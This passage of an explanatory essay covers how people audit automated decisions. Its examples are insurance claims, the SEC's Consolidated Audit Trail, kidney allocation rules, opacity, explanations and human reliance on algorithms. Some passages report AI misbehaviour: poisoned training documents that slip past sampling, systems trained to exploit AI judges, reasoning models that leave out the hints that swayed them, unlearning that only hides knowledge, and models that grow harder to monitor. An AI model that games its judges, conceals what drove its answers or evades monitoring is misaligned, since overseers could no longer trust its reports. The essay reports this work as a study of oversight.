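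The shortcut works only if somebody already suspects that group. If the insurer has 100 groups of this size and no idea which one to check, sampling 860 claims from each takes 90 days again, and about five groups would appear to differ by chance even if none did. Complaints can suggest where to look, but only for problems that customers notice. If the insurer never recorded the language of the documents, nobody can select those claims without opening the files.

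When there are too many decisions to read, reviewers can therefore still find problems by checking a well-designed sample. The hard part is choosing what to include. It makes sense to spend most of the reviewers' time on claims where they suspect problems and the rest on randomly chosen ones, since a targeted sample finds only problems that somebody has thought of.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

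A sample also needs a complete record to draw from, and creating one can be an enormous project. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the shared record of US share and options orders that Berman wished he had when he investigated the flash crash. Before it existed, regulators got much of their data from brokers through questionnaires called "blue sheets", and later through an electronic version. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the electronic blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they leave out cancelled orders, which investigators need to catch people who place orders they never intend to complete.

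CAT collects a report on each step of an order, from its arrival at a broker to its execution or cancellation, and links the reports so that a regulator can follow the order through several brokers and exchanges. The SEC proposed CAT in 2010, adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that it was fully in place in July 2024.

The 2016 plan expected 58 billion records a day. In 2024 CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times as many. Price quotes for options account for some of the growth. Their median number per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

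CAT's running costs also exceeded the SEC's 2016 estimate of about $55.8 million a year, with the first budget for 2025 coming to more than $248 million. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes SEC chairman Paul Atkins as complaining that the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". But the cost per million records was lower than planned, at about $1.60 based on the 2025 budget and 2024 volumes, compared with about $3.80 based on the 2016 figures. The overrun came from the number of records, which CAT's operators do not control.

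The SEC has since let the operators drop some requirements, and CAT's budget for 2026 is about $156 million. The SEC has also removed personal information from CAT, which the American Securities Association, an industry group, had called "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In January 2026 it approved an amendment under which CAT no longer has to collect customers' names and addresses. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but to identify the customer they have to ask the brokers separately, often through the old blue-sheet system.

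In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of CAT's purpose, cost, management and security. On 20 November it proposed to take CAT over from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and fund it with money from Congress. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

The proposal would also require most firms' clocks to be accurate to within 50 milliseconds. Two firms' clocks could both meet this standard and still differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for Knight Capital's faulty router to make about 150 trades. Even a record of every order may therefore not show which of two firms acted first.

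Nobody reads all 611 billion events a day. Regulators run surveillance programs on the data or search it with a particular question in mind. CAT should save them most of the three months that Berman's colleagues spent assembling share data in 2010. Like the flash-crash records, however, it does not include the trading programs' rules.

### Auditing rules instead of cases

If a system applies the same rules to every case, an auditor can examine the rules. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, applied this approach to the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Local organisations offer each kidney to patients in an order set by national policy. The kidney deteriorates while they work down the list, and nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. Staff can offer a kidney out of sequence if they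 expect the normal process to fail, but this passes over higher-priority patients.

The researchers built software to recommend which kidneys to offer out of sequence. It estimates the probability *p* that one of the first 100 offers will succeed. Keeping a kidney in sequence has a cost of 1 if none of those offers succeeds, and taking it out of sequence has a cost of β if one of them would have. The expected costs are 1 − *p* and β*p*, so it is better to keep the kidney in sequence when

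*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + β).

The researchers mainly used β = 0.5, which treats wasting a kidney as twice as bad as bypassing patients unnecessarily. This value of β gives a threshold of two-thirds.

The software's rules are short enough for a person to read. One covers kidneys that have a good quality score and come from donors with high creatinine (a sign of kidney injury) whose recorded cause of death was not lack of oxygen. For each rule, the researchers calculated a 99% confidence interval for the share of kidneys fitting it that were accepted early. The software uses a rule only if this interval is entirely above or entirely below two-thirds. It has two sets of rules, and it leaves a kidney for individual review if neither set gives a clear answer or if they contradict each other.

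In a test on 21,574 kidneys, 113 rules settled 20,181 cases and left 1,393 unsettled. At five minutes a case, one person would need about 225 working days to read all the files. At an hour a rule, the same person could read the rules in about 14 working days. Approving the rules would also cover future kidneys, at least until somebody retrained the model.

The system with readable rules was slightly less accurate. It was right for 80.2% of the kidneys, compared with 81.5% for a more complex model that people cannot read. But a reader can notice that a rule applies to donors less than 65 cm tall, which would be hard to notice from individual files, and ask whether height matters or is only a sign that the donor was a baby.

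A rule can be reasonable and still give the wrong answer in most of the cases it covers. Suppose 60% of the kidneys that match a rule would find an early taker. The software sends all of them out of sequence because 60% is below its two-thirds threshold, and it is wrong about 60% of them. The threshold is that high because the software counts keeping a kidney in sequence when it won't find an early taker as twice as bad as the opposite mistake. For the 3,060 kidneys on which only one set of rules gave a clear answer, the recommendations were right less than 61% of the time. An auditor who approves such a rule also approves this trade-off, and patients who lose their place might want a say in it. Somebody also still has to check a sample of cases, because a rule doesn't show whether a nurse typed the right creatinine reading for a particular donor.

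### Training data that nobody can read

An auditor may also want to know what data a model learned from. Suppose a language model's training data contains ten trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 230,000 years to read it all.

Sampling works for common features of such data, like the share of documents in French, but not for rare ones. If someone has planted 1,000 malicious documents among the ten billion, a random sample of 30,000 has a 0.3% chance of including any of them. A computer can search the whole collection, but only for things somebody has thought to look for.

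The kidney researchers trained their models on only 100,674 kidneys, which the insurer's ten reviewers could read in about 105 days. But reading every entry would not have shown which of a donor's two kidneys a patient accepted, because the records of accepted offers identify only the donor. For 23% of donors, the researchers had to rely on a convention. If the records showed one early acceptance and surgeons had transplanted both kidneys, the researchers counted both as accepted early.

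The researchers also excluded 16,056 kidneys whose donors' records showed signs of out-of-sequence placement, because they wanted to study the normal process. The models were therefore trained on kidneys that staff had kept in sequence, although the software is meant to recognise those that should be placed out of sequence. An auditor would find this exclusion in the description of how the researchers built the data set, but could not find it in the data itself.

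### Using AI to audit AI

As an experiment, the researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6, rather than doctors, review the 113 rules. The agent chose 18 research papers and two other documents and compared the rules with them. It kept 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and suggested reversing eight, including the rule about donors with high creatinine. For that rule, it cited recent studies suggesting that kidneys from donors with acute kidney injury can do well after a transplant. If so, the staff who rejected them may have been too cautious.

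This finding is plausible, but the audit's setup may have influenced it. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize high-creatinine rules, and six of the eight proposed reversals concerned kidney injury. The agent also chose its own literature and criteria. It gave specific reasons for the eight reversals and several of the referrals, then sorted the remaining rules by type, so it did not review most of the 62 approved rules individually. The researchers call the audit exploratory and leave clinical validation to future work.

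AI auditors can still be very useful. Suppose a second AI system reads all 200,000 of the insurer's claims, catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions. It flags 900 errors and 1,990 correct decisions. If the ten reviewers read 960 of these 2,890 claims, they find about 300 errors a day instead of five.

The reviewers would find it much harder to check the auditor. The auditor passes about 197,000 claims a day, of which 100 are errors, so the reviewers would have to read nearly 2,000 passed claims, or two days' work, to find one mistake. A better auditor would leave fewer errors to find, so confirming that it was better would take longer.

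An AI auditor is less useful if it shares components, and therefore errors, with the system it checks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that language models used as judges may also agree too readily with the systems they judge. If developers train a system to score well with an AI judge, the system may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

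An auditor can be tested by planting errors for it to find. Reid and colleagues recommend this for human reviewers, and it also works for AI. If the auditor catches 90 of 100 planted errors, it probably catches between 83% and 94% of errors of that kind. The test provides little evidence about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. For those, Reid and colleagues suggest having people work out the right answers to real past cases with plenty of time, then comparing these with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. Checking an AI auditor therefore still depends on people examining a small number of cases slowly.

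### More findings than people can handle

The AI auditor flags 2,890 claims a day, but the insurer's reviewers can read only 960, so the backlog grows by 1,930 a day. After 20 days there are 38,600 unread claims, or 40 days' work. Similarly, if physicians had accepted the agent's advice in the kidney audit, another 2,710 kidneys would have needed individual review on top of the original 1,393, almost tripling the number.

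Reid and colleagues call the general problem "oversight saturation", and each additional AI agent makes it worse. Reviewers who face constant requests may start approving them by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to set a maximum workload per reviewer and to monitor how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how many planted errors they catch.

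A large volume of records is hard to inspect even when each one is readable. When several agents work on a task together, their planning and decisions are spread over separate logs, much as share data was spread over many exchanges in 2010. Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers directly by giving them some completed tasks, asking them to reconstruct what happened and why, and measuring how accurate they are and how long they take.

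Sorting actions by risk, as in Ghanem's action envelope, reduces the reviewers' load. The insurer might have them read all flagged refusals of urgent surgery but only a sample of flagged windscreen repairs. If the load is still too high, Reid and colleagues say that the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To read every flagged claim on the day it arrives, the insurer would need about 30 reviewers instead of ten, or would have to limit its system to about 66,000 claims a day.

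## Rules learned from data that nobody wrote

An insurer may be unable to say why its system refused a particular customer if the system learned its rule from data and no person wrote it. This can happen even if the insurer has enough reviewers to read every claim and a complete record of each one. The record can contain every fact the system used and every step of its arithmetic, but no reason for the refusal.

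### A refusal made of weak signals

Suppose the insurer used to have a written rule against paying for accidents that happened before the policy began. Whoever wrote the rule could explain its purpose, and the insurer could show a refused customer the two dates that decided her claim.

The insurer then adds a fraud check learned from two million past claims, each of which investigators had marked as honest or fraudulent. Engineers choose the data, the goal and 400 yes-or-no facts about a claim, but nobody chooses how much weight each fact gets. Instead, a training program starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the resulting predictions with the investigators' verdicts and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

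Each claim starts with a score of −4, and the system adds the weight of every fact that is true of it. A score of *s* corresponds to an estimated probability of fraud of

1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

which is 1.8% for a score of −4 and 50% for a score of 0. The system refuses any claim that scores above 0. For one customer, 100 of the facts are true. To keep the sum simple, suppose 70 of them have a weight of 0.15 and the other 30 have a weight of −0.2. Her score is

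−4 + 70 × 0.15 − 30 × 0.2 = 0.5

or a 62% estimated probability of fraud, so the system refuses her claim.

The 70 facts include that her claim arrived on a Monday, that she had changed her phone number in the past year and that her photographs of the damage were in landscape format. Each of these alone would have raised the estimate only from 1.8% to 2.1%. No single fact was necessary for her refusal either, because her score would still have been above 0 if any three of the 70 had been false. If any four had been false, the system would have accepted the claim, and there are 916,895 ways to choose four facts from 70.

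With the right version of the model and the original inputs, an auditor can reproduce the score of 0.5 exactly, which shows that the system applied its rule correctly. But this insurer may refuse claims only on grounds stated in its policy, and the policy does not mention Mondays. The auditor therefore also has to determine whether the 70 facts together are evidence of fraud or of something else that past investigators tended to treat with suspicion, such as a recent house move. Reproducing the score does not answer that question. If a person had written the same points system, the auditor could at least ask them why Mondays count.

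Each fact always has the same effect in this system, which makes it easier to follow than most current AI systems. In a neural network, the effect of one fact can depend on the others, and 400 facts form 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million groups of three.

### What makes a process opaque

The best-known definitions of opacity come from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The insurer's system is opaque in the first sense to a new employee who has not read the manual. A large simulation is essentially opaque to everyone, because it performs too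 many calculations too quickly for any person or group to follow.

By these definitions, the refusal above is barely opaque, since anyone with a calculator could check a sum of 100 weights in a few minutes. That person would still not fully understand the refusal, which suggests that the definitions are too narrow. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, reaches this conclusion with a different argument. He first objects that Humphreys does not say which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as the solution of a set of equations for one moment in time, a scientist may well know them all. If they are as small as single additions, they probably do not all matter.

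Beisbart imagines a "super-scientist", Susan, who knows every calculation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may know that a variable went above 1 at one step, and know the values at the step before, without understanding that those values are the reason. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. Beisbart therefore calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

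His main example is the climate model HadCM3, which predicted that sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. It is fairly easy to know why the model gave this figure. Scientists set certain starting conditions and equations, and tests indicate that the program solves the equations well enough. Understanding the figure is much harder, because it also requires being able to work out how the figure would change if, for example, the modellers treated clouds differently.

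The insurer's model passes that test, because anyone can subtract 0.15 and see the result. It is opaque in another way. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif uses the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between lacking insight into how a model operates and lacking insight into what it represents. The insurer's staff can see exactly how the weights produce a score, but they do not know what feature of the world makes landscape photographs a sign of fraud. With a large neural network, they may not know how the model operates or what it represents.

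In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a supplier refuses to show the insurer its model. A court can order disclosure, or the supplier can use cryptographic proofs of the kind Kroll and colleagues proposed. The second is a lack of skill. A claims manager who cannot read code learns nothing from seeing it, but can hire somebody who can. The third is the scale of machine learning and its mismatch with human reasoning. A training program keeps whatever combination of signals reduces errors, whether or not it corresponds to an idea that people use. This opacity remains even after full disclosure to the best engineers. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021), Alvarado argues more generally that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limitations of the people looking at it.

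People complained about such systems before machine learning was widely used. Rosenberg's (1980) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, examined large programs that people had written line by line. Some had changed so much that they no longer had identifiable authors, a theme of her supervisor, Joseph Weizenbaum. Rosenberg held that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it and for what. Booking clerks may find an airline's reservation system clear while the analysts who have to modify it cannot understand it.

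Rosenberg's central claim was that incomprehensible systems force people to trust them. Users of a large system often had to choose between doing the computer's work themselves and accepting its output uncritically. She doubted that better programming methods would be enough, because they could make a program easier to read without making it clear whether the program addressed the problem people had bought it to solve. Her argument also applies to the insurer's model, even though it has only 400 weights and nobody needs to read any code. Her further claim that the resulting trust is unjustified is open to dispute.

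### Trusting a process without understanding it

Most patients cannot explain how a blood test works, but they are right to believe the result if the laboratory is good. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) develop this idea into a theory they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine rather than by luck from a bad one, the next cup is more likely to be good.

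On this theory, researchers can be justified in believing the results of a simulation even if they cannot follow its steps. They need evidence that it is reliable, which Durán and Formanek say can come from four sources:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program carries out the intended calculation, and validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy closely agreed on when it would peak, although one had it reaching 5–10% more people.
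- **History.** The techniques used to build the model have a record of past successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts judge the assumptions and say what range of results would be credible.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation strong evidence, and expert opinion by itself rather weak. They also require researchers who trust a test to have reasons for thinking it is reliable, which Goldman's theory does not require. Those reasons need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. For the insurer, it ends in practice with people who slowly work out the right answers to a sample of claims by hand.

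The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026) describes an argument by John Symons and Jack Horner that software errors are not randomly distributed. A typical scientific program has more than 100 million possible paths, far too many to test, and success on the tested paths may reveal little about the rest. This is a serious problem for anyone who tests a program on cases they chose themselves. It is less serious for the insurer, which can draw a random sample of real claims and get a fair estimate of the error rate among those claims, however the faults are arranged in the code. The sample does not cover paths that those claims seldom or never take, or kinds of claims that the insurer has not yet received.

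### Where a track record runs out

Rare events are the clearest example. The insurer's reviewers could check 19,200 ordinary claims and learn almost nothing about how the system would handle claims from a burst dam. Even if the system had handled five comparable disasters without failing, the calculation behind the rule of three would rule out only failure rates above 45%. The insurer could invent test claims, but they would reflect the insurer's own assumptions about what a disaster looks like.

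Durán and Formanek acknowledge that validation is difficult where data are scarce. In climate science, they say, the justification comes largely from expert knowledge, which they consider a weak source. Climate experts can at least reason from the physics in the model's equations, but nobody has a comparable theory of why the insurer's 400 weights should hold after a burst dam. Computational reliabilism does not justify trusting the system in such a case, which seems right. The example therefore doesn't refute the theory, but the insurer still has no guidance on the decision.

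A change in the population is more dangerous because the insurer has a long track record and may not notice that it no longer applies. Suppose the insurer launches an app that saves photographs in landscape format, reminds customers every Monday to submit their claims and asks them to register a phone number, which the system logs as a change. Together, these can add 0.45 to the score of an honest claim. A customer who would have scored −0.3 now scores 0.15, and the system refuses her claim, even though the model is the same and customers are as honest as before.

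Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a successful history in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one. It is difficult to recognise a new domain in time. The insurer could detect the extra refusals by sampling, but only after the system had made them, and a random sample might take weeks to reveal them if they affected a small group of customers. Someone who knew what the model was using as evidence could have predicted them before the launch, which is a practical advantage of the understanding that Beisbart's Susan lacks. In a related objection to computational reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, Alvarado argues that opacity matters most to people who need to know how a device fails. Written rules fail in new circumstances too, but people can reread them and ask which assumptions no longer hold.

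In the last case, the system works very well, and the customer whose claim it refused wants to know why. The insurer might reply that its system is right 99.5% of the time, but that figure covers all claims, most of which are easy to judge. The model estimated a 62% probability that her claim was fraudulent, so even if the model's estimates are accurate, 38 of every 100 customers with her score are honest.

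A better model would raise the 62% but still not give her a reason. If the insurer tells her that the accident happened before her policy began, she can produce a document with the right date, but she can do nothing if it tells her that claims like hers are usually fraudulent. Durán and Formanek set out to explain when researchers may believe a result, and a track record may well justify the insurer in suspecting her. But her policy does not list suspicion as a ground for refusal, whether or not the law entitles her to an explanation.

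Human decision-makers often fail here too, by refusing on a hunch and finding a respectable reason afterwards. The insurer can avoid the problem by using the score only to choose which claims to investigate, and refusing a claim only if an investigator finds a ground in the policy. Honest customers whose claims the score flags would then wait longer for their money, but would not lose it because of a pattern nobody can explain.

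### What an explanation can establish

The insurer might instead use software to explain the refusal. One common type of explanation lists the facts that contributed most. Another describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "we would have paid if these four facts had been different". Both can be accurate and still mislead. A list of five facts would account for only 0.75 of the 10.5 points that counted against the customer. An explanation of the second type could truthfully name any of 916,895 sets of four facts, and the insurer might choose one that omits anything embarrassing.

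An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the result. A plausible explanation may not be faithful. People can test for faithfulness by changing the stated reason and running the system again, but they should look at the change in the score as well as the decision, because a reason can contribute to a decision without changing it. For example, suppose a system refuses a customer's claim partly because it arrived on a Monday. If the claim had arrived on a Tuesday, the score would have been different, but the system might still have refused it.

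Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes plausibility an especially poor guide to whether an explanation is accurate. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned something that had affected its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

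Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The experiment also looked only at what the models left out, and the reasons they did give may have influenced their answers too. But it shows that a model can write out a full argument for an answer without mentioning the factor that decided it. So if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a customer's nationality, an auditor cannot conclude that nationality had no effect. To find out, the auditor has to change the nationality and compare the results.

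Even a faithful explanation does not show that a decision was correct or permissible. If the insurer's software accurately reported all 100 facts and their weights, the auditor would still have to decide whether they justified a refusal.

### Reading the model itself

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network is doing by examining its internal parts. The smallest natural part is a neuron, a unit that computes one number from its inputs and passes it on. For years, many researchers considered neurons poor units to study because a single neuron often responded to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate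 these concepts and studied that model instead.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret, but he blames ordinary design problems, which later improvements largely removed. In a better-designed network of the same size, trained on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. The cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in much larger models too. A technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that researchers can describe neurons in language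 models concisely and predict when they will activate.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in answers about both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates that neuron does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

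*Media Monitor* reports, however, that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. The number of neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. A person tracing one answer would therefore have far more to read in the larger model, even if every neuron were clear.

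Each of the insurer's 400 facts has an obvious meaning, yet the refusal is still hard to justify or explain. If Cammarata is right, neural networks have readable parts. That would be a major advance, but explaining a decision also requires working out how thousands of parts combined and whether the combination makes sense.

Auditors can still use readable parts to look for specific problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that developers had trained into models. They also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and concluded that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model treated this way could pass a test of what it knows and still contain the facts, so examining the inside of the model provided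 evidence that its track record did not. Neurons were less useful for detecting harmful text, where classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of neural networks, through breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has given more attention to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and tracing the causes of particular unwanted actions. Other ways of monitoring models are also becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

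## When deferring to a system is reasonable

A reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning of the insurer's system may still disagree with its answer. The system is right about 99.5% of claims, so if she wants as few errors as possible, she should often accept its answer, even though a conscientious reviewer might feel that she ought to go with her own judgement.

### Reliance that turns out badly

A person over-relies on a system when she accepts an output that the evidence available to her should have led her to question, whether or not the output turns out to be wrong. For example, a system might refuse a claim because a police report dates the accident to the day before the policy began. Nothing in the file contradicts the report, so the reviewer approves the refusal, and a month later the police correct the date. The reviewer accepted a wrong decision, but she did not over-rely on the system.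 A colleague would over-rely if he approved a refusal without opening a file marked "check by hand", even if the refusal was correct.

The word "available" needs a limit, because a person with unlimited time could find almost any evidence. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could, with her best effort, recognise that it contradicts the system. They exclude evidence that she could not reasonably be expected to use, for instance because of her workload. A reviewer with 1.44 seconds for each claim would therefore not be over-relying when she let errors through, and the fault would lie with whoever set her workload.

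Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it, so there are four outcomes. The table shows them for a reviewer who examines 10,000 claims, 50 of which the system decided wrongly. She catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overturns |
|---|---|---|
| System right (9,950 claims) | 9,751 | 199 |
| System wrong (50 claims) | 20 | 30 |

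Many researchers would call the 20 accepted errors over-reliance and the 199 wrongly overturned decisions under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this usage in about ten of the 22 studies they reviewed. These definitions are easy to apply, but under them the reviewer with the mistaken police report would be over-reliant. They also don't account for what people would have decided without the advice.

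Another ten studies use two measures that depend on the answer a person gives before she sees the advice. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which she keeps her answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which she switches when her answer was wrong and the advice is right.

Researchers need both measures because the same change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to switch to right advice when explanations included examples than when they only listed important features. But people who saw examples were less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that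 could easily be due to chance. The insurer should not assume that explanations will help its reviewers spot errors.

### The case for accepting every decision

The accuracy argument for deference has three premises:

1. The system makes fewer errors than the person would.
2. The person cannot tell well enough which of its decisions are wrong.
3. The aim is to make as few errors as possible.

If all three are true, overruling the system adds more errors than it removes, so the person should accept its decisions even when she disagrees. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls this the "track-record" argument and credits it to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who wrote about human authorities. On this view, even a compromise between her opinion and a more reliable source's may make her less accurate.

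The reviewer in the table corrects 30 errors and introduces 199, so 219 claims end up wrong instead of 50. She is not obviously incompetent, since she spots most of the errors and leaves 98% of the correct decisions alone. But the system makes almost 200 correct decisions for every error, so she has far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

To find when review helps, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. Per claim, she removes *ce* errors and adds *w*(1 − *e*), so her review reduces errors only if

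*ce* > *w*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *w* < *ce* / (1 − *e*).

With *e* at 0.5% and *c* at 60%, *w* has to be below about 0.3% for review to do more good than harm. Even a reviewer who caught every error would do more harm than good if she wrongly overturned more than about 0.5% of correct decisions. In either case, more than half of the reviewer's reversals have to be right, but only 13% are in the table.

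The same reviewer would improve the results of a worse system. If it had made 500 errors, she would correct 300 and introduce 190, leaving 390. She would introduce as many errors as she corrected if the system's error rate were about 3.2%. If developers keep improving a system and its reviewers' skills stay the same, the reviewers will eventually make its results worse.

The reviewer's disagreement with the system is a good reason to check a decision again, though a poor one to reverse it. The system is wrong on 13% of the 229 claims where she disagrees with it, compared with 0.5% of all claims. If the insurer sends those 229 claims for a slower second examination that gets 95% of them right, about 31 errors remain in total, fewer than the system makes alone.

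### How much reliance is appropriate

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, noticed that the usual definition of over-reliance can lead to a contradiction. People who do better with a system than without it, but worse than the system alone, seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, and label this over-reliance.

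Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr(she follows the system | she and the system disagree).

She over-relies if her γ is higher than the rational decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower.

In the insurer's case, γ concerns the 229 disagreements. If nothing distinguishes the 30 in which the reviewer is right from the other 199, the rational level is 100%, so accepting every decision is not over-reliance. But if 40 of the files contain a document that supports her, and she is right about 25 of them, a rational reviewer would overrule the system on those 40 claims and defer on the other 189. Her γ would be 83%, and she would leave 40 errors, compared with 50 for a colleague who accepted every decision. He would be over-relying on the system because he ignored the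 documents.

A third reviewer might overrule the system on 40 of the disputed claims, chosen at random. His γ would also be 83%, but he would leave about 80 errors. Guo and colleagues call this "discrimination loss" and measure it separately from the loss caused by relying too much or too little. The two losses have different remedies. Somebody who misjudges the system's accuracy may only need to see its accuracy figures, but the third reviewer has to learn which documents matter.

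### Judges and radiologists

Bail judges in many US courts see an algorithm's recommendation but may ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or face a new arrest before the case ended. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release, 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18% of all its recommendations.

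Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate these outcomes from the differences between strict and lenient judges. They compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, so a judge would not look less accurate merely for being more lenient.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. In a survey, the judges who did better than the algorithm put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while those who did worse put more on demographic factors such as race. Those who did worse were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a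 case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Estimates of individual judges' performance are generally too imprecise for a court to reliably identify the better judges and let only them override the algorithm.

Judges follow recommendations partly for reasons other than the evidence about a defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%.

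In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, then compared their answers with the average opinion of five specialists. The AI, a 2019 model, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their answers towards them but did not perform better on average. The predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, and hurt when they were uncertain.

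The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-rays. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

Psychologists have also studied under-reliance. They call the tendency to avoid or discount an algorithm's advice, even when it outperforms people, "algorithm aversion", and it is especially likely after people see the algorithm make a mistake. The bail study shows that overriding an algorithm too often can do harm, though it does not show that the judges distrusted the algorithm.

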